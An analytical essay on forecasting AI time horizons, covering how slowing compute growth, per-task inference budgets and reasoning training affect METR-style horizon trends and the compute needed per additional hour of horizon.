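Compute may not keep growing at its past rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that larger investments take longer to turn into usable chips. A company can rent $30 million of computing almost immediately. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $10 billion to $30 billion data centre with its own power plant takes two to three. A new chip factory could cost $300 billion and take four to five years.

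To forecast the effect on time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues use a proportion:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

The estimate of the past ratio covers only OpenAI, because it had the most data on both trends. The spending figures come from tax filings from OpenAI's early years as a non-profit and later estimates from Epoch AI. Converting dollars into FLOP required assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how much of the time they were busy. The totals include training and experiments but not inference.

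The compute forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that the growth rate from 2029 to 2030 continues afterwards and that the price of chips per FLOP keeps falling at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

If compute had stayed on trend, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. Under OpenAI's compute projection, they would do so in 2033, four years later. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

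The delay is longer at higher reliability because the 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon. It needs more doublings to reach the same length, and the extra doublings come after compute growth has slowed. Suppose both horizons double every 7 months for the next 42 months and every 14 months after that. If the 50% horizon has to double seven times to reach one month, an 80% horizon a fifth as long has to double about 9.3 times.

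| Horizon | Doublings needed | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 49 months | 56 months | 7 months |
| 80% | 9.3 | 65 months | 88 months | 23 months |

Both horizons complete six doublings before the slowdown. The 50% horizon then needs one slow doubling, and the 80% horizon needs 3.3 slow doublings. Longer tasks have longer delays because they also need more slow doublings.

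Without a slowdown, the choice of reliability matters much less. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, raising reliability from 50% to 80% shifts the date for one-month tasks by about a year at the long-run rate of growth, and by a few months at the faster recent rate. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, the same change adds another three years to the delay. The change is equivalent to a little more than two doublings, which suggests that each doubling after the slowdown would take nearly two years.

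The forecast's dates already look too late. The best recent models can reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week, a length they would have reached in late 2027 if the horizon had doubled every 207 days since o3. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress may depend less on compute than earlier estimates implied, because horizon growth sped up and compute growth did not. The forecast is more useful for estimating how far a slowdown in compute growth could delay progress than for predicting dates. Whitfill and colleagues describe it similarly, calling the scenario primarily illustrative and offering a calculator for trying other compute paths.

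The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether it affects one company or the whole industry. The forecast uses OpenAI's compute to explain OpenAI's algorithmic progress, but companies learn from each other's methods. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that if a developer kept its spending flat but still benefited from cheaper chips and shared improvements in methods, its effective compute would double about 55% as often as the frontier's. Under a power law, its horizon would also double 55% as often, or about every 13 months if the frontier's doubled every seven. The gap in hours would widen indefinitely, even though both developers would eventually succeed at almost all tasks of any given length. But if every company cut its experiments, there would be fewer new methods to share.

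### Changing the assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues tested how much their conclusions depend on several of these assumptions. Accounting for research staff makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. If hiring slowed by the same proportion as compute, which is plausible because the same investment pays for both, the cut would be the full 50%. But Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, faster than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. With that figure, and compute growing fourfold a year, the cut would be closer to 40%.

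They also examined what happens if training and experimental compute grow at different rates. The simple proportion still holds if experimental compute's share of the total is λ/β times training compute's share, which they consider plausible. With λ/β at 0.95, however, training would have to take about half of R&D compute, which does not fit well with their assumption elsewhere that it takes only a tenth. The result therefore depends on the two kinds of compute growing at similar rates.

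This could matter in a slowdown. If a developer doubled its experimental compute only once a year but kept doubling its training compute twice a year, the horizon would double about 1.3 times a year, with γ at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95. A forecast based only on total R&D compute, nine tenths of it experimental, would give about 1.0. The developer could not do this for long, since training would soon take up most of the budget, but it could make the slowdown milder in its first years.

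The assumption that γ is constant had the largest effect on the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast with the flexible curve from the Llama and Qwen data, in which γ falls as compute grows. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. When γ falls, each doubling of the horizon takes more doublings of compute than the one before, so more of the progress happens after compute growth has slowed. They conclude that the main forecast gives a lower bound on the delay if returns are falling and an upper bound if they are rising.

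Since then, the version with falling returns has done badly. Models seem to have reached one-week tasks in 2026, before the projected slowdown began, although the lengths of METR's longest tasks are uncertain. A falling γ was already hard to reconcile with the historical trend. If γ fell while compute grew steadily, horizon growth should have slowed between 2018 and 2025, but it did not. The bend in the Llama and Qwen data could be real for those families, and later changes in training could have made up for it at the frontier. The bend could also come from how the horizons were estimated.

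### When AI contributes to research

All these forecasts leave out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to sustain progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such speedup.

Kwa and colleagues took a middle position in METR's original study. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and greater investment in algorithms to make up part of the difference. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial amount of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons are now about that long, so this assumption deserves more scrutiny than it did in 2025.

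Several forecasting models do include the feedback. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier ones, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both divide AI research into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, the research input rises, software becomes more efficient, and effective compute grows faster than training compute alone would allow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of this approach. If compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates, its median forecast is for AI to have automated more than 99% of AI R&D by late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035.

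Tadepalli asks whether the feedback could sustain itself if compute and human staff stayed fixed. In this model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, since the tasks that only people can do would otherwise limit progress. It also has to do more research per unit of inference compute, because a fixed amount of compute would be spread over more and more tasks. Both improvements must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

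Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. The time people took on 96 of METR's tasks suggests that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research work that still requires people. The scenario holds compute fixed, so only the 46% of horizon growth that came from better methods counts. The estimated automation rate was still 3.45 times what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Efficiency improved at only 1.07 times the required rate, and both numbers are very uncertain. Both rates met their requirements in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

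In Tadepalli's model, knowing the exact share of horizon growth due to methods would remove only about 1% of the uncertainty over whether the acceleration occurs, while knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45%. But the model leaves out training compute and experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop the process. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues depends on a compute bottleneck, but it assumes that the feedback does not occur.

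Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough additional labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is close to 0, additional labour is useless without more compute. Whitfill and Wu, in a study Tadepalli cites, estimated the elasticity at 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and at −0.10, or effectively zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. So if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, horizons could keep growing quickly through a compute slowdown once AI does much of the research. If new methods must be tested in training runs nearly as large as those for the leading models, the delays in the forecast are much more plausible.

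## Compute spent while a model works on a task

The estimates so far relate a model's time horizon to its training compute, but a trained model's horizon also depends on how much compute it may use on each task. A model that can reason for longer, try again after a failure or work past a token limit will often complete longer tasks. Some of the growth in METR's chart could therefore come from larger per-task budgets.

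Repeated attempts show how large this effect could be. The example model from earlier had a 64-minute horizon and a 20% chance of success on tasks of 4 hours 16 minutes. If it made four independent attempts at each of those tasks and could recognise a correct one, it would complete 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of them, and its horizon would be more than four hours. The real gain would be smaller, since repeated runs on the same METR task usually have the same outcome. Even so, the success rate of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions, rose from close to 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, according to figures quoted in a note on ability metrics by METR (2026).

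An elasticity can describe these returns. If Y is the time horizon and x is the budget per task,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d \log Y}{d \log x}.$$

The elasticity ε describes how the time horizon responds to compute used during a task, while γ describes the effect of training compute. If ε is 0.5, quadrupling the compute used during a task doubles the horizon. The model has reached a plateau when ε is 0, and more compute then doesn't lengthen the horizon.

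### METR's token limits

METR wants its headline numbers to show the best a model can do regardless of cost, so it tries to set token limits high enough that they don't affect the results. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast episode recorded in September 2025, Rein put the limit at about 8 million tokens per run. METR raised it to 32 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the interface to that model made each action use more tokens.

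METR then checks whether the token limit was high enough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it recalculated the horizon at every smaller limit, counting runs unfinished at that point as failures. The horizon rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably not have raised it much.

This check covers only additional tokens used in the same way. METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour for the same model in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. When more tokens stop producing gains in one setup, a better setup might still produce them.

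### Experiments with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models on five benchmarks with far larger compute budgets than usual. When a run became too long for a model to read at once, software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs they learned after each submission whether it was correct.

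The next table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level in common use. The last column converts each result to the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming scores rise with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
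| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets would do little more to raise scores on either software benchmark. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but is less clear for TerminalBench, where the gain was small partly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving at the 10-million limit. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models.

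On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. In AISI's separate cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

These gains are partly due to generous scoring. A run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they were not. Users who cannot check answers would get less from extra compute.

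AISI also converted its cybersecurity results into time horizons at 80% success. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. These figures imply that ten times as many tokens make the horizon 4 to 4.5 times as long (ε of 0.60 to 0.65). The test on Llama and Qwen implied that ten times the training compute makes it 2.8 times as long, though that test used other tasks and a 50% success rate.

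AISI's estimates probably overstate how much a larger token budget helps. Models in the cybersecurity tests received confirmation when they succeeded, and AISI calculated the results at smaller budgets by cutting off longer runs. A model told that it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them better.

The token budget also affects how fast horizons seem to grow. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months.

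### Ord's estimates of hourly cost

If longer horizons require larger budgets, the best models may become too expensive to use for the tasks they can complete. In December 2025, Ord estimated in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that models had become 4,000 times larger over seven years and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. He acknowledged that researchers had also made AI far more efficient, so we cannot infer from these increases how much costs have risen.

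He proposed tracking the hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by that horizon. If a two-hour task costs $10 in tokens, the hourly cost is $5. The hours are human working time, so the result is comparable to a wage.

METR told Ord that he could not use its total spending because it sometimes keeps running a model long after performance has levelled off. He instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots the horizons of several models against spending on tokens. On each curve he marked the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he called the sweet spot. Up to that point, ε is above 1, so the horizon grows faster than the cost. Beyond it, each additional hour costs more than the average so far.

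Hourly costs at the sweet spot ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the plateau, at $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 an hour for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. One attempt by o3 at a task that long would therefore cost $525. Since half of such attempts fail, each completed task would cost about $1,050, while an engineer would cost $180.

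GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 for tasks 2.7 times as long. This gives an ε of roughly 0.3, so ten times the spending would double the horizon.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times the inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to get the same performance. With γ at 0.454, this implies a rough ε of 0.454/1.4, or 0.32. The agreement with the GPT-5 figure may be a coincidence, because that figure uses only two points from one chart.

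Ord found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to have higher hourly costs. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend was partly due to unsustainable increases in inference compute. If so, practical uses of AI would fall further and further behind the trend.

He acknowledged that the sample was small, that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models seemed to be estimates that might be several times too high. He also noted that some models waited until they had almost run out of tokens before submitting an answer, so they may have made progress that the chart did not show.

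### Whether inference scaling explains the recent gains

Ord makes a stronger claim in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He argues that developers largely stopped getting gains from larger training runs on text and turned to reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason at length. He attributes most of the resulting improvement to the additional reasoning. Users would have to pay for that reasoning on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later use.

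Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that more inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve at some budget. But it argues that reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks that no amount of inference compute would have let them solve before, including many of METR's. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that newer models improved mainly by solving new tasks and succeeding more consistently. The newer models needed fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks they analyzed.

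Gains in time horizon are hard to divide between training and inference when newer models make better use of additional tokens. Suppose an older model reaches a time horizon of one hour with a given token budget and does no better with more. A newer model also reaches one hour with that budget, but reaches four hours with ten times as many tokens. The larger budget accounts for the newer model's whole gain from one hour to four, but it wouldn't have helped the older model, so the improvement required both the new training and the additional tokens.

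In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of what a human would cost. An increase in tokens doesn't always qualify, because a task that takes a person twice as long would normally take a model more work too. If AI's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost as tasks get longer, progress can continue without AI losing its price advantage.

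Greenblatt expects costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length until a model approaches its limits, after which returns become much worse. On work that is easy to check, for instance, eight times the compute might only double the horizon. Better models would mainly extend the range of task lengths over which costs stay proportional. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, but the curves in his post use invented data. He considers the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception, because they probably depended in part on using much more compute relative to human cost.

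This distinction is useful, but it does not refute Ord, because his hourly cost already divides by task length. Ord and Greenblatt mainly disagree about whether the ratio has been rising. Greenblatt's more damaging criticism is that METR's curves show what a model had achieved when METR cut its run off early, which may be much less than it could achieve by planning for a small budget. Ord accepted this but noted that the hourly cost at the sweet spot can rise even when a new model is better than its predecessor at every budget.

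AISI's evidence favours Greenblatt. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any model had needed. The token count rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. An exponent of 1 would mean that long and short tasks need the same number of tokens per human hour, and a lower exponent would mean that long tasks need fewer tokens per human hour.

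However, in AISI's own illustration, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, which does not fit those exponents well. If this means a thousandfold increase for a task sixty times as long, the exponent is about 1.7, and tokens per human hour rise steeply. The comparison behind the earlier exponents also combines results from different models and counts tokens, whose prices vary. It therefore makes a large rise in hourly cost less likely but does not rule one out.

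METR responded that cost was not yet a major concern. On the podcast, Rein estimated that running a model on longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person, though he did not have exact numbers. He mentioned caching, which makes it cheaper for a model to reread text it has already processed. He expected costs to matter more once models could make good use of larger budgets, and he wanted METR to measure success and cost together.

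AISI's spending suggests that Rein was closer to the truth than o3's $350 an hour might imply. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which would buy half an hour of an engineer's work at Ord's rate. AI may still be expensive per completed task if most runs fail, so AISI's partner Irregular recommends dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as models spend more tokens on runs that will fail anyway.

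### Returns per generation and per dollar

A hypothetical example shows how much the two kinds of return can differ. An old model has a two-hour horizon, and running it on a two-hour task costs $10. Its successor has a four-hour horizon, and running it on a four-hour task costs $30. The horizon has doubled, but a dollar spent on a task at the horizon now buys 8 minutes of human-equivalent work, down from 12.

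If every generation repeated this pattern, the hourly cost would pass $120 after eight generations. The horizon would then be 512 hours, and one attempt at a task of that length would cost about $66,000. METR's chart would show the eight doublings but not that people had become cheaper than the model.

To find out how much the model itself has improved, we need to know how it performs when we spend less on running it. In the next table, we assume that ε is constant over the relevant range of spending.

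| ε of the new model | Horizon on $10 per task | Horizon at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (on the plateau) | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 0.3 | 2.9 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 0.6 | 2.1 hours | 2.2 hours |

The old model's horizon is two hours by either standard. With ε at 0, the new model would have doubled that horizon without the additional spending. With ε at 0.6, close to the value from AISI's cybersecurity tests, nearly all of the gain came from the higher spending. If longer tasks naturally take more work, as Greenblatt argues, the last column is fairer because its budget grows with the task.

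Comparing tasks by hourly cost also means treating a four-hour task as worth exactly twice as much as a two-hour task. A comment in *The Scaling Sequence Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* calls this an implausible simplification. If finishing a whole project is worth far more than finishing its parts, a higher hourly cost may be worth paying.

According to METR's note on metrics, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while performance at the frontier keeps requiring more money. Both can happen because developers and users can spend the savings on harder tasks. If prices keep falling, high costs would delay the practical use of a capability rather than prevent it. For example, if a model's first successes at week-long tasks cost three times as much as a person, and the price of that performance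 fell by two-thirds each year, the model would match the human price after one year.

### Time horizons at a fixed cost

Plotting horizons at a fixed cost would remove the effect of larger budgets from the trend. If spending per task grows by a factor of X each year, the yearly growth of the horizon at fixed spending is approximately

$$H_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{H}{X^{\varepsilon}}.$$

If H is 3.4 (METR's original figure), X is 3 (an invented value) and ε is 0.3, the result is 2.4. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the training compute needed per additional hour of horizon rises by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.2, so recalcitrance would be rising faster than METR's headline trend suggests. The correction is negligible if METR's limits are so generous that ε is close to 0.

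If token prices fall, horizons could also grow faster at a fixed dollar budget than at a fixed token budget, because the same money would buy more tokens each year. Part of that growth would come from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, which do not make models easier to improve.

When AISI held the budget constant at 2.5 million tokens per task, horizons on its cybersecurity tasks still doubled every 4.7 months, so larger token budgets cannot explain all the progress on those tasks. They may explain some of it, because the trend is steeper at 50 million tokens. METR's GPT-5 chart shows the horizons of several models at any given cost in dollars, but Ord noted that his analysis lacked a plot of hourly cost against release date.

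METR has since introduced the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an AI does at least as well as a person with the same budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, tried to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already heavily optimised. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup would take a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. METR considers its estimate for people very uncertain, and one task cannot show how fast the expenditure horizon is growing.

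## Growth of time horizons against growth of compute, 2019 to 2026

Recalcitrance, measured as the compute needed for one more hour of time horizon, changes each year by a factor of G/H, where G and H are the annual growth factors of compute and of the time horizon. The earlier examples used invented values for both. Published estimates give different ratios for different years, and for the longest period the ratio also depends on whose compute we count.

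### Doubling times and compute growth

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. According to figures that Whitfill and colleagues collected, OpenAI's total R&D compute, which includes experiments, grew three- to fourfold a year from 2018 to 2025. The calculations below assume 3.5-fold annual growth for OpenAI.

If compute grows fivefold a year, recalcitrance stays constant when the horizon doubles every 157 days and falls when it doubles faster. With 3.5-fold growth, the doubling time that keeps recalcitrance constant is 202 days. The last two columns of the table show the factor by which compute per additional hour changes each year.

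| Period and estimate | Doubling time | Yearly growth of the horizon | Using training compute | Using OpenAI's R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, METR's original study | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| 2019–2025, METR in January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| Since 2023, METR in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Since 2024, METR in January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold | 0.29 | 0.20 |
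| METR's November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The November figure comes from press coverage and is best read as a rate for recent models, with an unknown margin of error.

From 2019 to 2025, each additional hour of time horizon took more training compute than the last. This holds for every doubling time in the confidence interval of METR's original estimate (166 to 240 days). When OpenAI's R&D compute is used instead, the compute needed per additional hour was close to constant, and whether it rose or fell slightly depends on which of METR's two estimates for those years is used.

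The estimates since 2023 and 2024 imply falling recalcitrance with either compute series, though sometimes by a narrow margin. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and the upper end is just above the break-even point for training compute. METR gave no interval for the 89-day estimate, where one is needed most.

The long-run estimates also mix slow years with fast ones. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's newer suite. The horizon therefore doubled every 7.3 months, or grew about 3.1-fold a year. Up to GPT-4, compute per additional hour thus rose by about 60% a year measured by training compute, and by about 12% a year measured by OpenAI's R&D compute.

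The horizon then hardly moved for the rest of 2023. A GPT-4 version released that November had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 151 days measured from the first GPT-4, but every 116 days measured from the November 2023 version. The later starting point shortens the doubling time by nearly a quarter because it leaves out eight months with almost no change in the horizon.

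The choice of tasks had an effect of similar size. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's original suite and 89 days on the new one. Because the doubling time is so short, this 20-day difference raises the yearly growth of the horizon from 10-fold to 17-fold. ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times matter less than either of these choices, since they moved doubling times by less than 10%.

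It seems fairly certain that the compute needed for each additional hour of time horizon has fallen since 2024, but the rate is unclear. It may have fallen by 50% a year, or by 80%.

### The speed-up as a test of proportional growth

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumes that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The years since 2024 provide a test of this assumption because horizon growth changed a great deal.

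A doubling every 3.6 months means about 1.9 times as many doublings a year as METR's original trend. If the growth rates of time horizons and compute were proportional, compute would also have had to double 1.9 times as often. Training compute would have grown about 21-fold a year instead of fivefold, and OpenAI's R&D compute about 11-fold instead of 3.5-fold. *METR Time Horizons* reports no such acceleration in compute, so the rule of proportional growth has failed for periods of two or three years.

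It does much better over the whole period. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of about 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 16 times since GPT-2, or grown about 4.4-fold a year over seven and a half years. That rate falls between the growth rates of the two compute series. On this calculation, compute per additional hour rose by about 14% a year measured by training compute, and fell by about 20% a year measured by OpenAI's R&D compute.

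The horizon may therefore have fallen behind compute in 2023 and since caught up, which would be consistent with proportional growth. But two exponential trends whose growth rates stay within a factor of two of each other will often look roughly proportional over a long enough period. The forecast needs the relation to hold over the next few years, and it has already failed over a period of that length.

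In the earlier growth equation, horizon growth equals γ times the combined growth of training compute and methods. If γ stayed at 0.454 and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, METR's original trend implies that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 3 each year. The 3.6-month doubling time implies a multiplier of about 32.

A tenfold jump in the yearly gain from research would be extraordinary. If methods instead kept improving threefold a year, γ would have had to rise from 0.454 to about 0.86, meaning that the same increase in effective compute lengthened the horizon far more than before. The trends alone are not enough to determine which of these happened. But the value of 0.454 was measured on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, before developers trained models extensively to reason, so there is little reason to expect that value to apply to the newest models.

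### Why growth sped up

A leading explanation is that developers, who had used nearly all their training compute for pretraining (the initial training on text), began to use a rapidly growing share for reinforcement learning. That share can grow quickly only while it is small, as this invented example shows.

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth from the year before |
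|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 50-fold |
| 2 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 25-fold |
| 3 | 125 | 50% | 62.5 | 5-fold |

Total compute grows fivefold every year, but compute for reinforcement learning grows much faster until it makes up half the total. After that, it can only grow as fast as the total. If reinforcement learning drives the horizon, the horizon's growth speeds up for two years and then slows again, leaving the models above the old trend by a margin that no longer increases.

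If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for two years instead of every 207 days, it would double about three extra times and end up nearly nine times as long as the old trend predicts. Developers would have gained the equivalent of almost two years of progress at the old rate. Recalcitrance would have fallen for a while because the new kind of training had been neglected, and would then return to its earlier path.

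There is good evidence that training for reasoning played a part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models and found a one-time jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. The steeper trend could continue, so the gains from reasoning training may not all be one-time.

However, time horizons grew less in response to increased reinforcement learning than some people had expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, and several training runs had been much larger than GPT-4's, but neither change produced a very large jump.

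Greenblatt also dated the speed-up later than METR's trend since 2024 suggests. He estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On these estimates, with training compute growing fivefold a year, recalcitrance was still rising by about 27% a year in 2024 and started to fall only in 2025.

Better methods are another explanation, though the distinction partly depends on how improvements are classified, since learning to use reinforcement learning effectively was itself an improvement in methods. If developers can keep finding improvements of this kind, the fast trend may continue even if the gain from each one is temporary. Computer chips, for example, improved steadily through a series of different techniques. Nobody has shown that AI research can produce such a series, and a few years of data provide little evidence either way.

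AI systems have also begun to help with the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. But that acceleration dates from October 2025, so it cannot explain why horizons began growing faster a year or more earlier. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that earlier speedup.

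Finally, developers may have improved their models most at the kind of work METR measures. All three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well. A fourth, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on work under those conditions.

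WeirdML is weak evidence on its own, since it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. But if targeted training explains much of the speed-up, developers concentrated their effort on problems that responded well to it, and the fall in recalcitrance would apply only to those problems, not to improving AI in general. Targeted training seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, because it also fits the weaker results on open-ended work in METR's November update.

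Two causes discussed earlier, larger budgets per task and the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, probably contributed less.

### Exponential, piecewise and superexponential curves

A one-time change in the growth rate has very different implications from growth that keeps accelerating. In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to distinguish the two by fitting eight curves to each of its four measures. It used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line means exponential growth and an upward-bending curve means superexponential growth.

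The simplest candidate was a single straight line. Two others allowed the slope to change, either between reasoning models and other models or at a date chosen by the fitting procedure. The remaining five curved upwards continuously, ranging from one that accelerated slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI scored the curves on predictions instead. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated this. The main score was the average error on models released within the next six months. Epoch AI also removed models, or blocks of dates, to see whether a different curve would then score best.

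Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures that had accelerated. For time horizons measured in hours, this means exponential growth at two rates, with a jump in between. Several upward-bending curves did about as well on individual measures. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine the exact rate of growth, but it was much more confident in rejecting a single exponential trend since 2023.

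The curve that performed best had an advantage over the others because it used information about which models reason, and Epoch AI made that distinction after seeing how well reasoning models performed. The distinction is also blurred, because reinforcement learning, larger inference budgets and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The result therefore supports a change around the time of reasoning models but doesn't identify which of these developments was responsible.

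When the date of the bend in METR's trend is estimated from the data, it falls in about March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April for the 80% horizon. OpenAI did not preview o1, its first reasoning model, until that September. The cause of the bend could still date from the autumn, because these fits use two connected lines, which cannot show a sudden jump. If the horizon jumped in late 2024, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach the new level in time.

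Noise in individual estimates makes it even harder to identify a curve over short periods, because growth can appear to slow or stay fast depending on which model is the endpoint. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 173 minutes in November. Those two models alone imply a doubling time of about eight months, slower than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a horizon of 289 minutes, which implies a doubling time of four and a half months since o3.

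The 80% horizon also grew quickly in later models, although some readers of METR's chart had seen clearer signs of a slowdown there after o3. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and the chart that Naam reproduces puts Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours in early 2026. The two figures are very uncertain and come from different versions of the suite, but the gap is far too large for a trend that had slowed to a doubling every seven months.

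### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI provides a partly independent check on METR's trend because it does not use human task times. Its growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024, at almost the same time as METR's trend steepened.

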